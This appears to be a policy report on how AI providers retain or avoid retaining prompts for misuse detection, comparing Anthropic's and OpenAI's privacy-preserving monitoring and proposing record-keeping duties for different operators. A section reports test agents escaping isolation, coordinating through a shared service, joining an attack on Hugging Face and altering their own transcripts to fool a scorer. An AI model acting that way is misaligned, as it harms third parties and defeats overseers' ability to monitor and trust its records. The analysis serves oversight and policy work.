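Clio first had a model describe each conversation briefly, leaving out names and other private details. Software grouped similar descriptions, and the model gave each group a title and a summary. Clio then dropped any group with too few users or conversations, and the model checked the remaining summaries for private details. Analysts saw only the groups that remained after these two steps.

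Anthropic also used the method to find misuse, such as a network of automated accounts writing spam to push web pages up the search rankings. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts used prompts with a similar structure.

Clio drops small groups to protect the privacy of people such as a patient with an unusual disease, but this also hides a lone attacker, so Clio is poor at detecting rare misuse. Anthropic also ran Clio on some business traffic for safety investigations, but it left out organisations with zero-retention agreements, the customers its newer system is meant for.

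A running note on each account would work better in the case of the stolen key. It might record that the account asked how to scan a hospital's network on Monday and how to reuse a password on Thursday. But a note that the account "asked about a cancer diagnosis" would still reveal Dubois's secret. Nobody could check a note for errors either, because the original request would be gone.

However, a system can't detect behaviour over time without retaining some information, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argued in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have both concluded that this information should include the full text, at least for some customers, and have focused on who holds it.

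### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, three months after it began requiring 30 days of storage for its most capable models. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reported on the public beta in late November. The system works as follows:

1. The customer sets up storage in its own cloud account, with Amazon or Google. It supplies the encryption keys, decides who may open the data and turns on a log of each access.
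2. When a request arrives, the usual real-time classifiers check it and the model answers.
3. The prompt and answer go to the customer's storage. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy of its own.
4. Software analyses a rolling window of this traffic. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, for stolen credentials, and for agents that go beyond what their users intended.
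5. If the software finds a worrying pattern, it writes a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can collect it from storage or have it sent to the system that handles its other security alerts.
6. The team opens the original conversations and decides what to do.

If the customer buys directly from Anthropic, Anthropic's systems scan the content. AWS runs the safeguards on Bedrock, and Google runs them on its own platform. In both cases, the data never leaves that company's environment. Support for Microsoft Foundry was planned but not yet available when the beta opened.

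Anthropic says regulated customers wanted their own staff to review flags because strict rules govern who may see material such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. Adding another company that holds client data is also slow, since a bank may have to notify its clients and change its contracts. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests of Claude Fable 5 under the June rule because doing so would have exposed its private test questions.

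In the September announcement, customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review were separate options that the customer had to turn on. Using EFS therefore doesn't guarantee all three, and an insurer should ask its software supplier which ones are active. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfer.

EFS also creates a copy that true zero retention would not. In the claims example, Anthropic's customer is the software firm, so the oncologist's letter would sit in that firm's cloud account. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, published by DeepLearning.AI in September, gives the storage period as the same 30 days. The firm may have promised the insurer to keep nothing, and it may guard its storage less well than Anthropic would. A thief who steals the firm's cloud password, not just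 its API key, might get a month of medical letters.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August. OpenAI's existing checks for zero data retention (ZDR) customers examine each interaction separately. PSP adds software that examines related interactions together to detect people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate several accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. It also checks for agents that continue after a user has told them to stop.

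In the version for zero data retention (ZDR) customers, the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls. In the other version, OpenAI stores the text, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI says its staff have no copy of those keys.

When the software finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account. Its staff don't see the text. The customer can investigate using its own records, and can choose to send OpenAI some of the content to appeal or to help investigate confirmed abuse. The exception for suspected images of child sexual abuse still applies.

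OpenAI promised to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By 23 November its API terms listed both versions and referred customers to the white paper and a setup guide. Customers who want ZDR with PSP must configure their own storage and meet further technical and operational requirements. A small firm might find that harder than accepting ordinary storage.

The terms also don't always let the customer choose between the two versions. If OpenAI withdraws a customer's ZDR for a particular model, it can store the content on its own infrastructure under what it calls *Private Retention*. For one of its services, OpenAI says this may cover flagged content and a sample of other requests. Hospitals with the right contract can still use Private Retention for patient data.

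The August preview said OpenAI staff could not open content stored this way because they lacked the keys. The November terms exclude human review "unless required by applicable law" and describe the logs as encrypted, but do not state who holds the keys. Both documents could be right if a legal order had to go through the customer. The terms refer to an appendix of the white paper for more information, but a hospital would want its contract to specify who holds the keys and whether legal orders must go through the hospital.

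### What each company learns from a flag

The two systems look alike, but OpenAI has been clearer about what reaches the model developer.

| After a flag | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Customer receives | A Safety Case without prompts or answers | The full alert |
| Developer receives | Not specified in the announcement | Category and severity |
| Who can open the text | Customer's staff | Customer's staff, and OpenAI's if the customer shares it |
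| Who can act | Customer; Anthropic's role is unclear | Customer, and OpenAI on the basis of the signal |

Anthropic says flags go directly to the customer but doesn't say in its announcement whether it also gets a copy or a count. This information matters most when the customer is dishonest. If OpenAI sees repeated "cyber, high severity" alerts from one account, it can suspend the account without reading any content. Anthropic would have to rely on the customer to report itself if it gets neither a copy nor a count.

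Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers under its ordinary zero-retention agreements. If it also keeps them under EFS, as it probably does, it would still know which single requests looked harmful. But it would not see the pattern across requests, and detecting that pattern is the reason for building the system.

Before Anthropic announced EFS, Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case material and the vendor to keep the alert. Within two weeks, Anthropic had largely adopted OpenAI's position.

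### When the customer is the suspect

A customer that controls the logs can delete them, edit them before an investigator arrives, or briefly switch off the storage while it does something it wants to hide.

The best reply is that the customer is honest in many of the cases these systems are meant to catch. Anthropic gives stolen enterprise credentials as one of its reasons for monitoring, and a bank whose key is stolen wants the evidence as much as Anthropic does. The scanning software also runs continuously, so it may raise an alert before anyone tries to delete the evidence. A provider could also refuse requests whenever the customer's storage stops accepting copies, though neither company's announcement describes such a rule.

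That reply is weaker when the customer is a reseller. The platform that served life scientists in unsupported countries normally reached Claude through a zero-retention service. Under EFS, a service like that could receive the alerts, and it might be slow to report people who pay it.

*Fingerprinted logs* would make tampering detectable. As the operator answers each request, it computes a short code from the text:

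fingerprint = H(random value, request, response)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, whose output is always 32 bytes long. The operator sends the customer the record and the random value, and keeps only the fingerprint. If the fingerprint were computed without the random value, someone could guess a likely prompt, such as "summarise the diagnosis of Dubois", compute its fingerprint and look for a match.

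After an incident, the customer gives an investigator the record and its random value. The investigator recomputes the fingerprint from them, and it won't match the operator's if anyone has changed even one letter of the record. If the customer deleted the record, the operator's list will still include a request for which the customer has no record. The operator has to compute the original fingerprint itself, because a dishonest customer could otherwise fingerprint a false record.

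Fingerprints for 50 million requests a day would take up 1.6 GB, a small fraction of the space the metadata needs. The operator could combine them in pairs, and keep combining the results in pairs until one code represents the whole day. If it gave that code to a regulator each evening, it couldn't later rewrite the list without being detected. To prove that one record belongs to a day of a million requests, the investigator would need only about 20 other codes.

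A fingerprint can't restore a deleted prompt, so its value depends on the consequences a customer faces for gaps in its log. A bank could lose access to the model and face questions from its regulator, but a criminal who opened an account with a stolen card would lose very little. Fingerprints therefore suit customers with a reputation to protect. They also do nothing to detect misuse. Changing one word of a prompt changes its whole fingerprint, so an analyst couldn't use fingerprints to find hundreds of slight variations of the same request.

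### Attacks spread over several customers

Customer-held storage also splits the evidence of an attack among customers. An attacker with keys stolen from 30 customers could send ten variations of a blocked request through each key. Each customer would see only ten of the requests, while an operator with one archive could see all 300.

Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement whether the software may compare different customers' accounts, and a bank might well object to such comparisons. On Bedrock the data stays with AWS, so comparing it with traffic that Anthropic serves directly would require the two companies to exchange some information.

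Operators can partly make up for this with labels and metadata. If 30 customers produced the same alert within an hour, OpenAI could notice from the categories alone. But each account must first trigger an alert, and ten attempts may be too few to do so. Shared network addresses could help link the accounts, as they did when Anthropic traced the accounts that were copying its models. A central archive would still work better against an attacker who changes addresses and works slowly.

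### Alarms the provider can't check

A provider that can't read the text can't tell whether an alarm is false, so someone at the customer has to check. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, a regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue itself.

The amount of work depends on the false-alarm rate, which neither company gave when it announced its system. Suppose a bank sends 50,000 of the 50 million daily requests in the earlier example. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of them, the bank would get 50 false alarms a day, or about four hours' work at five minutes each. If attacks were spread in proportion to traffic, the bank would face a real one about once every three weeks. By then, an employee would have dismissed about a thousand false alarms and might well dismiss the real one too. Software that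 judges patterns should raise fewer alarms than software that judges single requests, but a customer will find out how many only by using it.

Appeals are even harder. Suppose OpenAI restricts a toxicology laboratory's access because of a severe alert about biological weapons. The laboratory can appeal by showing OpenAI the conversations and explaining them, but it then gives up the confidentiality it signed up for. A law firm in the same position may have no right to disclose its client's documents. And the provider sees only the extracts that the customer selects.

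An independent reviewer bound by professional secrecy could read the conversations and report only whether the alarm was justified. The provider could also run a second, slower model over the same stored text and release only its verdict. Either would be better than banning a laboratory based only on a category and a severity level.

### Software that reads is still reading

DeepLearning.AI objected to both systems because the company's systems may still be able to see data that its employees can't. Software written by the company has to unlock a conversation to scan it, wherever the conversation is stored.

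Customer-held keys limit this access but don't prevent it. The customer's key service unlocks the data when the scanning software sends a request, and it can log each request so the customer can see how often this happens. The customer can also cut off the software's access. But while the software is working, the text is readable in its memory.

Real-time classifiers already read zero-retention traffic, and a program can't recognise Dubois or gossip about the diagnosis. This eases the concern about embarrassment more than the concern about power. Somebody can still lose access to a tool because of a label. The company can also change what the software looks for without moving any data, and a government might order it to do so. The GDPR treats automated analysis as processing too. Anthropic calls itself the data processor when it serves customers directly, but a regulator might regard it as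 a controller for the monitoring.

As of early September, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or precise criteria for what it flags. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic described the monitoring on X as "done via automated systems we provide to you". If that meant the software ran entirely inside the customer's environment, the customer could see all the data leaving that environment. But a dishonest customer could also test attacks against the detector until one went undetected, which is a good reason for a developer to keep the software on its own machines.

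*Confidential computing* could let customers check the scanning software without holding it themselves. The chip runs the scanner in a protected area of memory that the machine's administrators can't read. When the scanner starts, the chip computes a hash of its code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement is called a *remote attestation*. The customer's key service compares the signed hash with the hash of the approved version and releases the decryption key only if they match. If an employee altered the scanner to copy out prompts, its hash would change and the key service would withhold the key.

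Apple took a similar approach in 2024 with Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the hashes of its server software, and its devices won't send data to a server running any other software. Those servers keep nothing after they reply, so they couldn't spot an attack spread over two weeks. A misuse detector would also need encrypted storage.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argued that these methods give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone. OpenAI's August preview didn't say whether PSP uses them. Tetali also listed software updates, incidents and appeals among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because developers may have to change a detector within hours of finding a new attack. Protection arrives late if each customer must inspect and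 approve every version, but customers who accept every version automatically have to trust the company again.

Customers would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever inspected the code. A matching hash proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. Someone with physical access to the hardware, such as the data centre's owner, may also be able to break the protection. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing under $1,000, placed between a processor and its memory, to extract secrets from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD chips.

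Neither company has said whether a litigant suing it could obtain logs kept in a customer's storage. In US civil cases, a party has to produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control", and a litigant could argue that a company controls the logs if its software can open them. The company would have a better answer if it used attested hardware that releases only labels, because it could then say that it has no way to extract the text.

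### Consumers are left out

The New York Times case exposed consumers' chats, but none of these methods protects someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about a tumour. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that PSP doesn't cover ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, and Anthropic designed EFS for organisations.

Consumers don't have a security team to review alerts or a cloud account for storing a month of prompts, and many want their old chats available on every device. These difficulties apply mainly to customer-held storage. Apple's system serves ordinary phone users, and a provider could store chats under keys held on the user's devices. It would then have to give up some of its current uses of readable chats, including quality checks by contractors and human review of threats of violence. The gap more likely exists because banks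 can refuse to sign a contract, while consumers rarely negotiate one.

### Keeping records of named accounts

Targeted preservation lets an operator avoid keeping a general archive. The operator could start keeping an account's content after a court order, a tip from another company, or a series of classifier labels.

Counting labels by account, as in the earlier example, could greatly narrow the search. Even if the operator flagged 95 security testers and toxicologists along with the five malicious accounts, it would store the prompts of 100 accounts instead of a million, which would be much easier to defend under the GDPR. If a government ordered this storage, it would resemble the "quick freeze" that the CJEU accepts for phone records, although a freeze of future prompts would also have to meet the courts' requirements for content.

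OpenAI's Safety Retention is close to this design, but OpenAI has to tell the customer in writing before the storage begins. That gives an honest customer time to warn its own clients or switch models, and it also gives a dishonest one time to stop. A secret order would avoid that problem, but it should need a judge's approval because nobody affected could object.

An account can also cover many people. Under an order to preserve everything from the software firm's account, the operator would keep the letters of every patient whose claim passed through it. Where the application passes on a user name, as in the sample log, the operator could limit the order to one user. If a key was stolen, the operator could limit the order to requests from the thief's network address.

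Preservation can't recover deleted prompts, so it would have been little use against the extortionists who needed only three hours. Customer-held storage could help. If a hospital's supplier kept its own copy of the last 30 days of content, investigators could ask it to preserve what it had from before the attack, which a zero-retention operator couldn't supply. Asking would be safe only if they were confident that the supplier wasn't involved.

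## Four kinds of operator and the duty that would fit each

Customer-held storage suits a bank with its own security team. It would hardly apply to a company that rents out bare chips, and a developer that runs its own agents has no customer to hold the logs. A licence for large AI facilities could cover all of these businesses, so a single rule on records would fit some of them badly. The strictest simple rule would require every operator to keep all prompts and outputs for one year. The alternative would require operators to keep only usage metadata.

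### The two arguments

The argument for keeping everything has five premises:

1. Investigators can't detect or explain some serious misuse without stored requests.
2. The operator can read the requests it handles.
3. Nobody else can keep them as reliably.
4. Investigators need requests that are up to a year old.
5. Keeping everyone's requests does less harm than the misuse it helps to stop.

Therefore the operator should keep all prompts and outputs for one year.

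The argument for keeping only metadata has three:

6. Stored prompts and outputs can seriously harm the people they describe.
7. Usage metadata harms those people much less.
8. Usage metadata, combined with real-time checks that store nothing, is enough to deal with serious misuse.

Therefore the operator should keep usage metadata only.

Premises 1 and 8 contradict each other, and the published cases support premise 1. For example, Anthropic relied on stored conversations to understand the platform that served life scientists in unsupported countries. But premise 1 alone doesn't establish the one-year rule, which also requires the other four premises.

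| Premise | Accelerator rental | Platform for a bank or hospital | Service for the public | Developer's own agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Some misuse needs stored requests | Holds | Holds for slow attacks | Holds for slow attacks | Holds |
| 2. The operator can read requests | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 3. Nobody else can keep them as reliably | Fails | Fails | Mostly holds | Holds if agents can't alter them |
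| 4. A year is necessary | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven | Plausible |
| 5. Storage does less harm than the misuse | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| 6. Stored content can seriously harm people | Holds | Holds | Holds | Mostly fails |
| 7. Metadata harms them much less | Holds | Mostly holds | Mostly holds | Matters little |
| 8. Metadata and real-time checks are enough | Fails | Fails for slow attacks | Fails for slow attacks | Fails |

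### A firm that rents out accelerators

A tenant of such a firm rents the machines, loads its own model and serves its own users. Tenant isolation, which keeps tenants out of each other's data, usually keeps the firm out too. To store prompts, the firm would have to install its own software inside every tenant's machines or demand their encryption keys. So premise 2 is false here, and a licence that required such access would give an intruder one place from which to read every tenant's traffic.

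The firm can learn a fair amount without content. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200 accelerator. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. They recorded each model ten times during inference and ten times during each of three types of training.

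Their software first decided whether the chip was doing AI work, then whether that work was training or inference. It was right 97 percent of the time on models they had left out of its training data. Guessing "training" every time would have been right for 55 percent of the recordings. Training stands out mainly because the chip has to update the model's parameters, which changes how it draws power.

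Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, got a similar result without extra equipment, using nine readings that NVIDIA chips already report, such as temperature, power draw and memory use, taken once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their software separated training from all other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly labelled about 3 percent of the other work as training.

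Unfamiliar hardware made the results worse. Software trained on one data-centre chip scored above 90 percent on another, but software trained on consumer graphics cards often scored below 50 percent on data-centre chips. A regulator would need to test any such method on the chips a firm rents out.

Gargiulo and Kulp's 97 percent figure also comes from a single chip and from people who weren't hiding anything. At a 3 percent error rate, a firm with 10,000 chips, none of them training a model, would get about 300 false "training" labels at any moment. One label is therefore weak evidence, but the same label on thousands of chips for several weeks would be worth asking the tenant about.

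Neither method identifies what the work is for. A hospital that trains a model to find tumours and a gang that trains one to write malware would both get the label "training". A server that summarises the letter about Dubois would look like one that writes phishing emails.

These labels are more useful for rules about the amount of training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Suppose one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a round figure, which is 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour:

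10²⁵ ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 7 million chip-hours

That is 10,000 chips running for 29 days. Ansari describes a proposal in which cloud companies count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. They would also check who owns the customer and its stated purpose for the computing. Chip-hours help less with inference, because Ansari found in September 2026 that the training thresholds in EU, US and UK policy don't cover it.

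Premise 8 fails for this firm because it can't check requests in real time and its records don't show a tenant's purpose. Keeping only metadata is still the right rule because the firm has nothing else to keep. Any duty to check prompts has to fall on the tenant.

Even physical readings need a limit. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals to reconstruct users' text from some kinds of model. Their own results barely changed when they reduced the detail of their recordings 256-fold, so a regulator doesn't need the finest measurements. A suitable duty would keep the label and discard the readings behind it:

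> The firm keeps each tenant's verified identity, its chip-hours by chip type, the chips' location, and a daily label of "training", "inference" or "other". It holds these records itself for one year. It deletes the raw readings within a day and does not open a tenant's memory or storage. A regulator may see a tenant's records once the tenant passes a published number of chip-hours, or earlier with the approval of an independent body. The firm encrypts each day's records under a separate key, destroys the key after a year, and lets an auditor test a random sample of expired days, including backups.

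Keeping records for a year is easier to defend here than for prompts, because most tenants are companies and a chip-hour total reveals little about any person. In the deletion test for this duty and the others, an auditor can confirm that the known copies are unreadable, but nobody can prove that an employee didn't make another copy beforehand.

### A platform that serves a bank or a hospital

A managed platform such as Bedrock can read requests, so premise 2 holds. Premise 3 fails because the customer can keep the content and often already has most of it. The insurer, for example, has the oncologist's letter.

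Platforms already have some of the necessary tools. AWS can write prompt logs to a customer's own storage. According to Ansari, Google can write the logs for other companies' models to a database table the customer owns, but only for requests sent to a regional address. A hospital that used Google's global address would get no such log, so a duty would have to cover every address at which the platform sells the model.

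Premise 5 fails because the records can describe people who have never heard of the platform. If a hospital sends 20,000 requests a day, many of them about its patients, a 30-day archive would hold 600,000 requests and a one-year archive 7.3 million. To keep all of them for its own purposes, the platform would also need an exception to the GDPR's ban on processing health data, and it probably has none.

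The metadata-only rule is more attractive here but has one serious gap. After a slow attack with a stolen key, nobody could work out what the thief had done. The hospital needs that information as much as the platform does, so it has a good reason to keep the content for a short time:

For models that the regulator lists as capable of serious cyber or biological misuse, the customer keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days in storage it controls. If the text is already in its own files, it may keep a reference instead of a second copy. The platform keeps exact usage metadata for 30 days, and a coarser version of that metadata and a fingerprint of each request for six months. The customer's staff may open content after an alert or an incident. Outside investigators need the customer's consent or a court order. The storage provider signs a record of each deletion, and an auditor compares a sample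 with the platform's fingerprints.

For this duty, the customer should be the organisation whose work is being done. In the claims example, that is the insurer. The software firm has a contract with the platform but less reason to hold medical letters. The insurer could still pay the software firm to run the storage.

A reseller shouldn't qualify, even if it calls itself a business customer, because it might protect the people who pay it. The licence could limit this arrangement to organisations that use the model for their own work. Platforms that resell access to strangers would then count as services for the public.

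European courts might still object to a law that made every hospital keep its prompts. Such a law would be more likely to survive a challenge than one that required a central archive, because the text would stay with an organisation that already knows the patient.

### A developer that serves the public

Members of the public can't easily store their own logs, so if anyone keeps the content for an investigation, it will usually be the developer. Premise 3 therefore mostly holds. Premise 1 also holds for misuse such as the romance scam from Cambodia, which metadata alone might not have revealed.

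The one-year rule fails on premises 4 and 5. No company appears to have published evidence that its investigators often need prompts from many months ago. Meanwhile, the archive grows every day, by 50 million requests in the case of the hypothetical platform.

| | All content for a year | Flagged content for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Requests stored | 18.25 billion | 1.5 million |
| Malicious requests among them | 18,250 | 1,350 |
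| Share that is malicious | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,100 |

The smaller archive would contain 90 percent of the past month's malicious requests and about one twelve-thousandth as much text as the full archive. It would lack the requests that the classifier missed and anything older than a month. That would hinder slow investigations, but keeping 18 billion private requests to avoid it would sacrifice a great deal of privacy.

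The developer already stores saved chats, so the one-year rule would also mainly affect people who had deleted a conversation or chosen a temporary one, often because they cared about its privacy. The New York Times case briefly had much the same effect.

Keeping flagged requests gives reviewers more context than it might seem. Chat software usually sends the earlier messages along with each new one, so a flagged request often includes the conversation that led to it. It doesn't include the user's other conversations, which is why the duty below adds a form of targeted preservation for accounts with several flags:

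> If the developer's own checks flag a request, the developer keeps it for 30 days. If a person confirms a serious violation, the developer keeps the relevant requests until the case ends, for at most two years. If an account collects five flags in a day, the developer keeps that account's later requests for 30 days. It keeps exact usage metadata for 30 days and a coarser copy for six months. Approved reviewers may open only flagged requests and preserved accounts, and police need a judge's order that names an account. An auditor uses ordinary accounts to send test conversations, some of which should trigger a flag. Once those conversations are due for deletion, the auditor searches for them in the archive and its backups.

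The wording refers to the developer's "own checks" because, under EU case law on automated analysis, a licence that ordered a developer to scan every prompt would be hard to defend. An EU version might also have to drop most usage metadata and keep only account data and, for a limited time, network addresses.

Even with these changes, a developer could still miss a patient attacker who never triggers a flag. Anthropic's 30-day archive is meant to catch such attackers, but a European government probably couldn't require a similar archive.

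### A developer that runs its own agents

The case for keeping content is stronger when a developer runs agents inside its own company, because members of the public aren't disclosing private matters in the requests and the agents may do things that nobody asked for.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent tries to turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. The agents got around both restrictions through a shared service for downloading software. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages there, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring software worked.

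A technical report by OpenAI describes three alerts from its infrastructure.

| Date | What set off the alert | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A sweep of network ports in the research environment | Traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | The failure of the download service | Found signs of a takeover, rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
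| 19 July | Unusual requests to identity systems | Stopped the test and linked it to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

None of these alerts depended on reading an agent's text, so supporters of metadata-only records can fairly say that such records triggered the alert each time. But better records alone wouldn't have fixed OpenAI's handling of the warnings. OpenAI didn't stop the agents for good after the first two alerts, although on 27 June the staff on call had found that agents were using the service as a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the report as showing that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs.

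Reading the agents' reasoning might have helped, because it revealed their intentions. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made that estimate in hindsight, but it is believable because many agents wrote openly about cheating.

Two staff members of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and unedited reasoning of a single agent, and a copy of 1.2 million entries from the message board. The investigators pieced those entries together into more than 70,000 messages and files. They also interviewed nine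 OpenAI researchers.

Neither simple rule would have preserved the right evidence. Token counts would have shown only that agents were working hard on a difficult test. A rule to keep "prompts and outputs" would have saved parts of the transcripts but might have left out the message board, which was in a different system. The agents wrote many of their messages as folder names, so an operator that discarded folder names as metadata would have lost those messages.

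The investigators' difficulties are a useful guide to what a duty should require. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the times and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions. Many transcripts had small gaps, often because the agent's working environment had restarted. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

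Some agents also altered their own records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, showed an action or result that differed from what had happened. The alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI's report says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI was referring to a different set of logs. Either way, a developer should keep the main copy of the records where no agent can write to it.

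Premise 4 is plausible here, though it fails or lacks support elsewhere. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. It later dated the first file agents left in the download service to 20 April, the first message to 12 May and the first successful use of the service to reach the internet to 26 May. A 30-day log would have begun on 20 June and missed all three. OpenAI also went back through old training runs to learn how the behaviour had developed. A year is a reasonable margin for this kind of investigation.

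The volume is manageable. A developer running 10 million agent sessions a day, each 100,000 tokens long, would generate 4 TB a day at 4 bytes a token. That adds up to about 1,500 TB a year, which would fit on roughly 60 large hard disks.

The agents downloaded private data and working passwords from Hugging Face, so the transcripts probably contain some of both, along with instructions for repeating the attack. Transcripts from agents that help employees with their work will also include what those employees say. The archive therefore needs strict access rules, even though Premise 6 is much weaker here than for a public chatbot.

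Outside access is a separate problem because it currently depends on an invitation. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say the company was forthcoming and removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also say they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

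A reader who commented on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* suggested that the law should compel companies to accept investigators once an incident passes a set level of severity. That is a good basis for the access trigger:

The developer keeps the complete record of every agent that can use tools, including its instructions, its written reasoning, each action with the exact time and result, and the logs of any service that agents share. It stores these records and the model version for one year in a system that agents can't change, and sends the regulator a daily fingerprint of the records. If an agent enters a system that it had no permission to use, the developer tells the regulator, which may appoint investigators and set their questions. When the year ends, the developer deletes the records unless an investigation is open,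 and gives the regulator a signed list of what it deleted, which an auditor checks against the fingerprints.

Under this duty, the regulator could have sent investigators after agents first reached the internet on 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. That assumes OpenAI would have recognised and reported the event. One of its teams did see agents using the internet without permission around that time.

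Here, the fingerprints are meant to show an investigator that a developer, or one of its agents, hasn't deleted a transcript early. In the other duties, they are meant to show that content has been deleted, as when a patient wants proof that a hospital's supplier has deleted a letter.

### What current bills would require

US lawmakers introduced several AI bills in the summer of 2026 that mainly cover testing, reporting and shutdown. Tech Policy Press's *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, which would create a framework for testing models before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes another bill, which would require top AI companies to report incidents and be able to slow or suspend their models.

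The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require certain developers to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. According to the bill tracker PRIA, reports would be due within seven days after a company knows, or reasonably believes, that a reportable incident has happened. California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

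None of these headline duties requires storing prompts or outputs. The EU AI Act comes closer, since it requires some biometric systems to log the input behind a match and lets the AI Office order a company to keep documents for an investigation. Neither provision requires keeping everyone's requests for a year.

A duty to report can still depend on content. *The Frontier Act*, a House bill, defines a "critical safety incident" to include a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must materially increase the risk of catastrophe, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. A developer couldn't apply that definition using token counts. In every case that Wijk and colleagues saw from the July incident, when agents reasoned in writing about altering their transcripts, they discussed fooling the automated scorer, not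 people. Whether that meets the definition is debatable, and nobody could assess it without the transcripts.

Companies may be reluctant to put such material in a report that could become public. California addresses this by exempting reports of critical safety incidents from its public-records law, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack.

A seven-day deadline would also be tight for an incident of this size. The three investigators had transcripts OpenAI had already collected, and they used about $400,000 worth of AI processing to search them. After their first two days at the company, they had only about 285 of the 1,300 transcripts.
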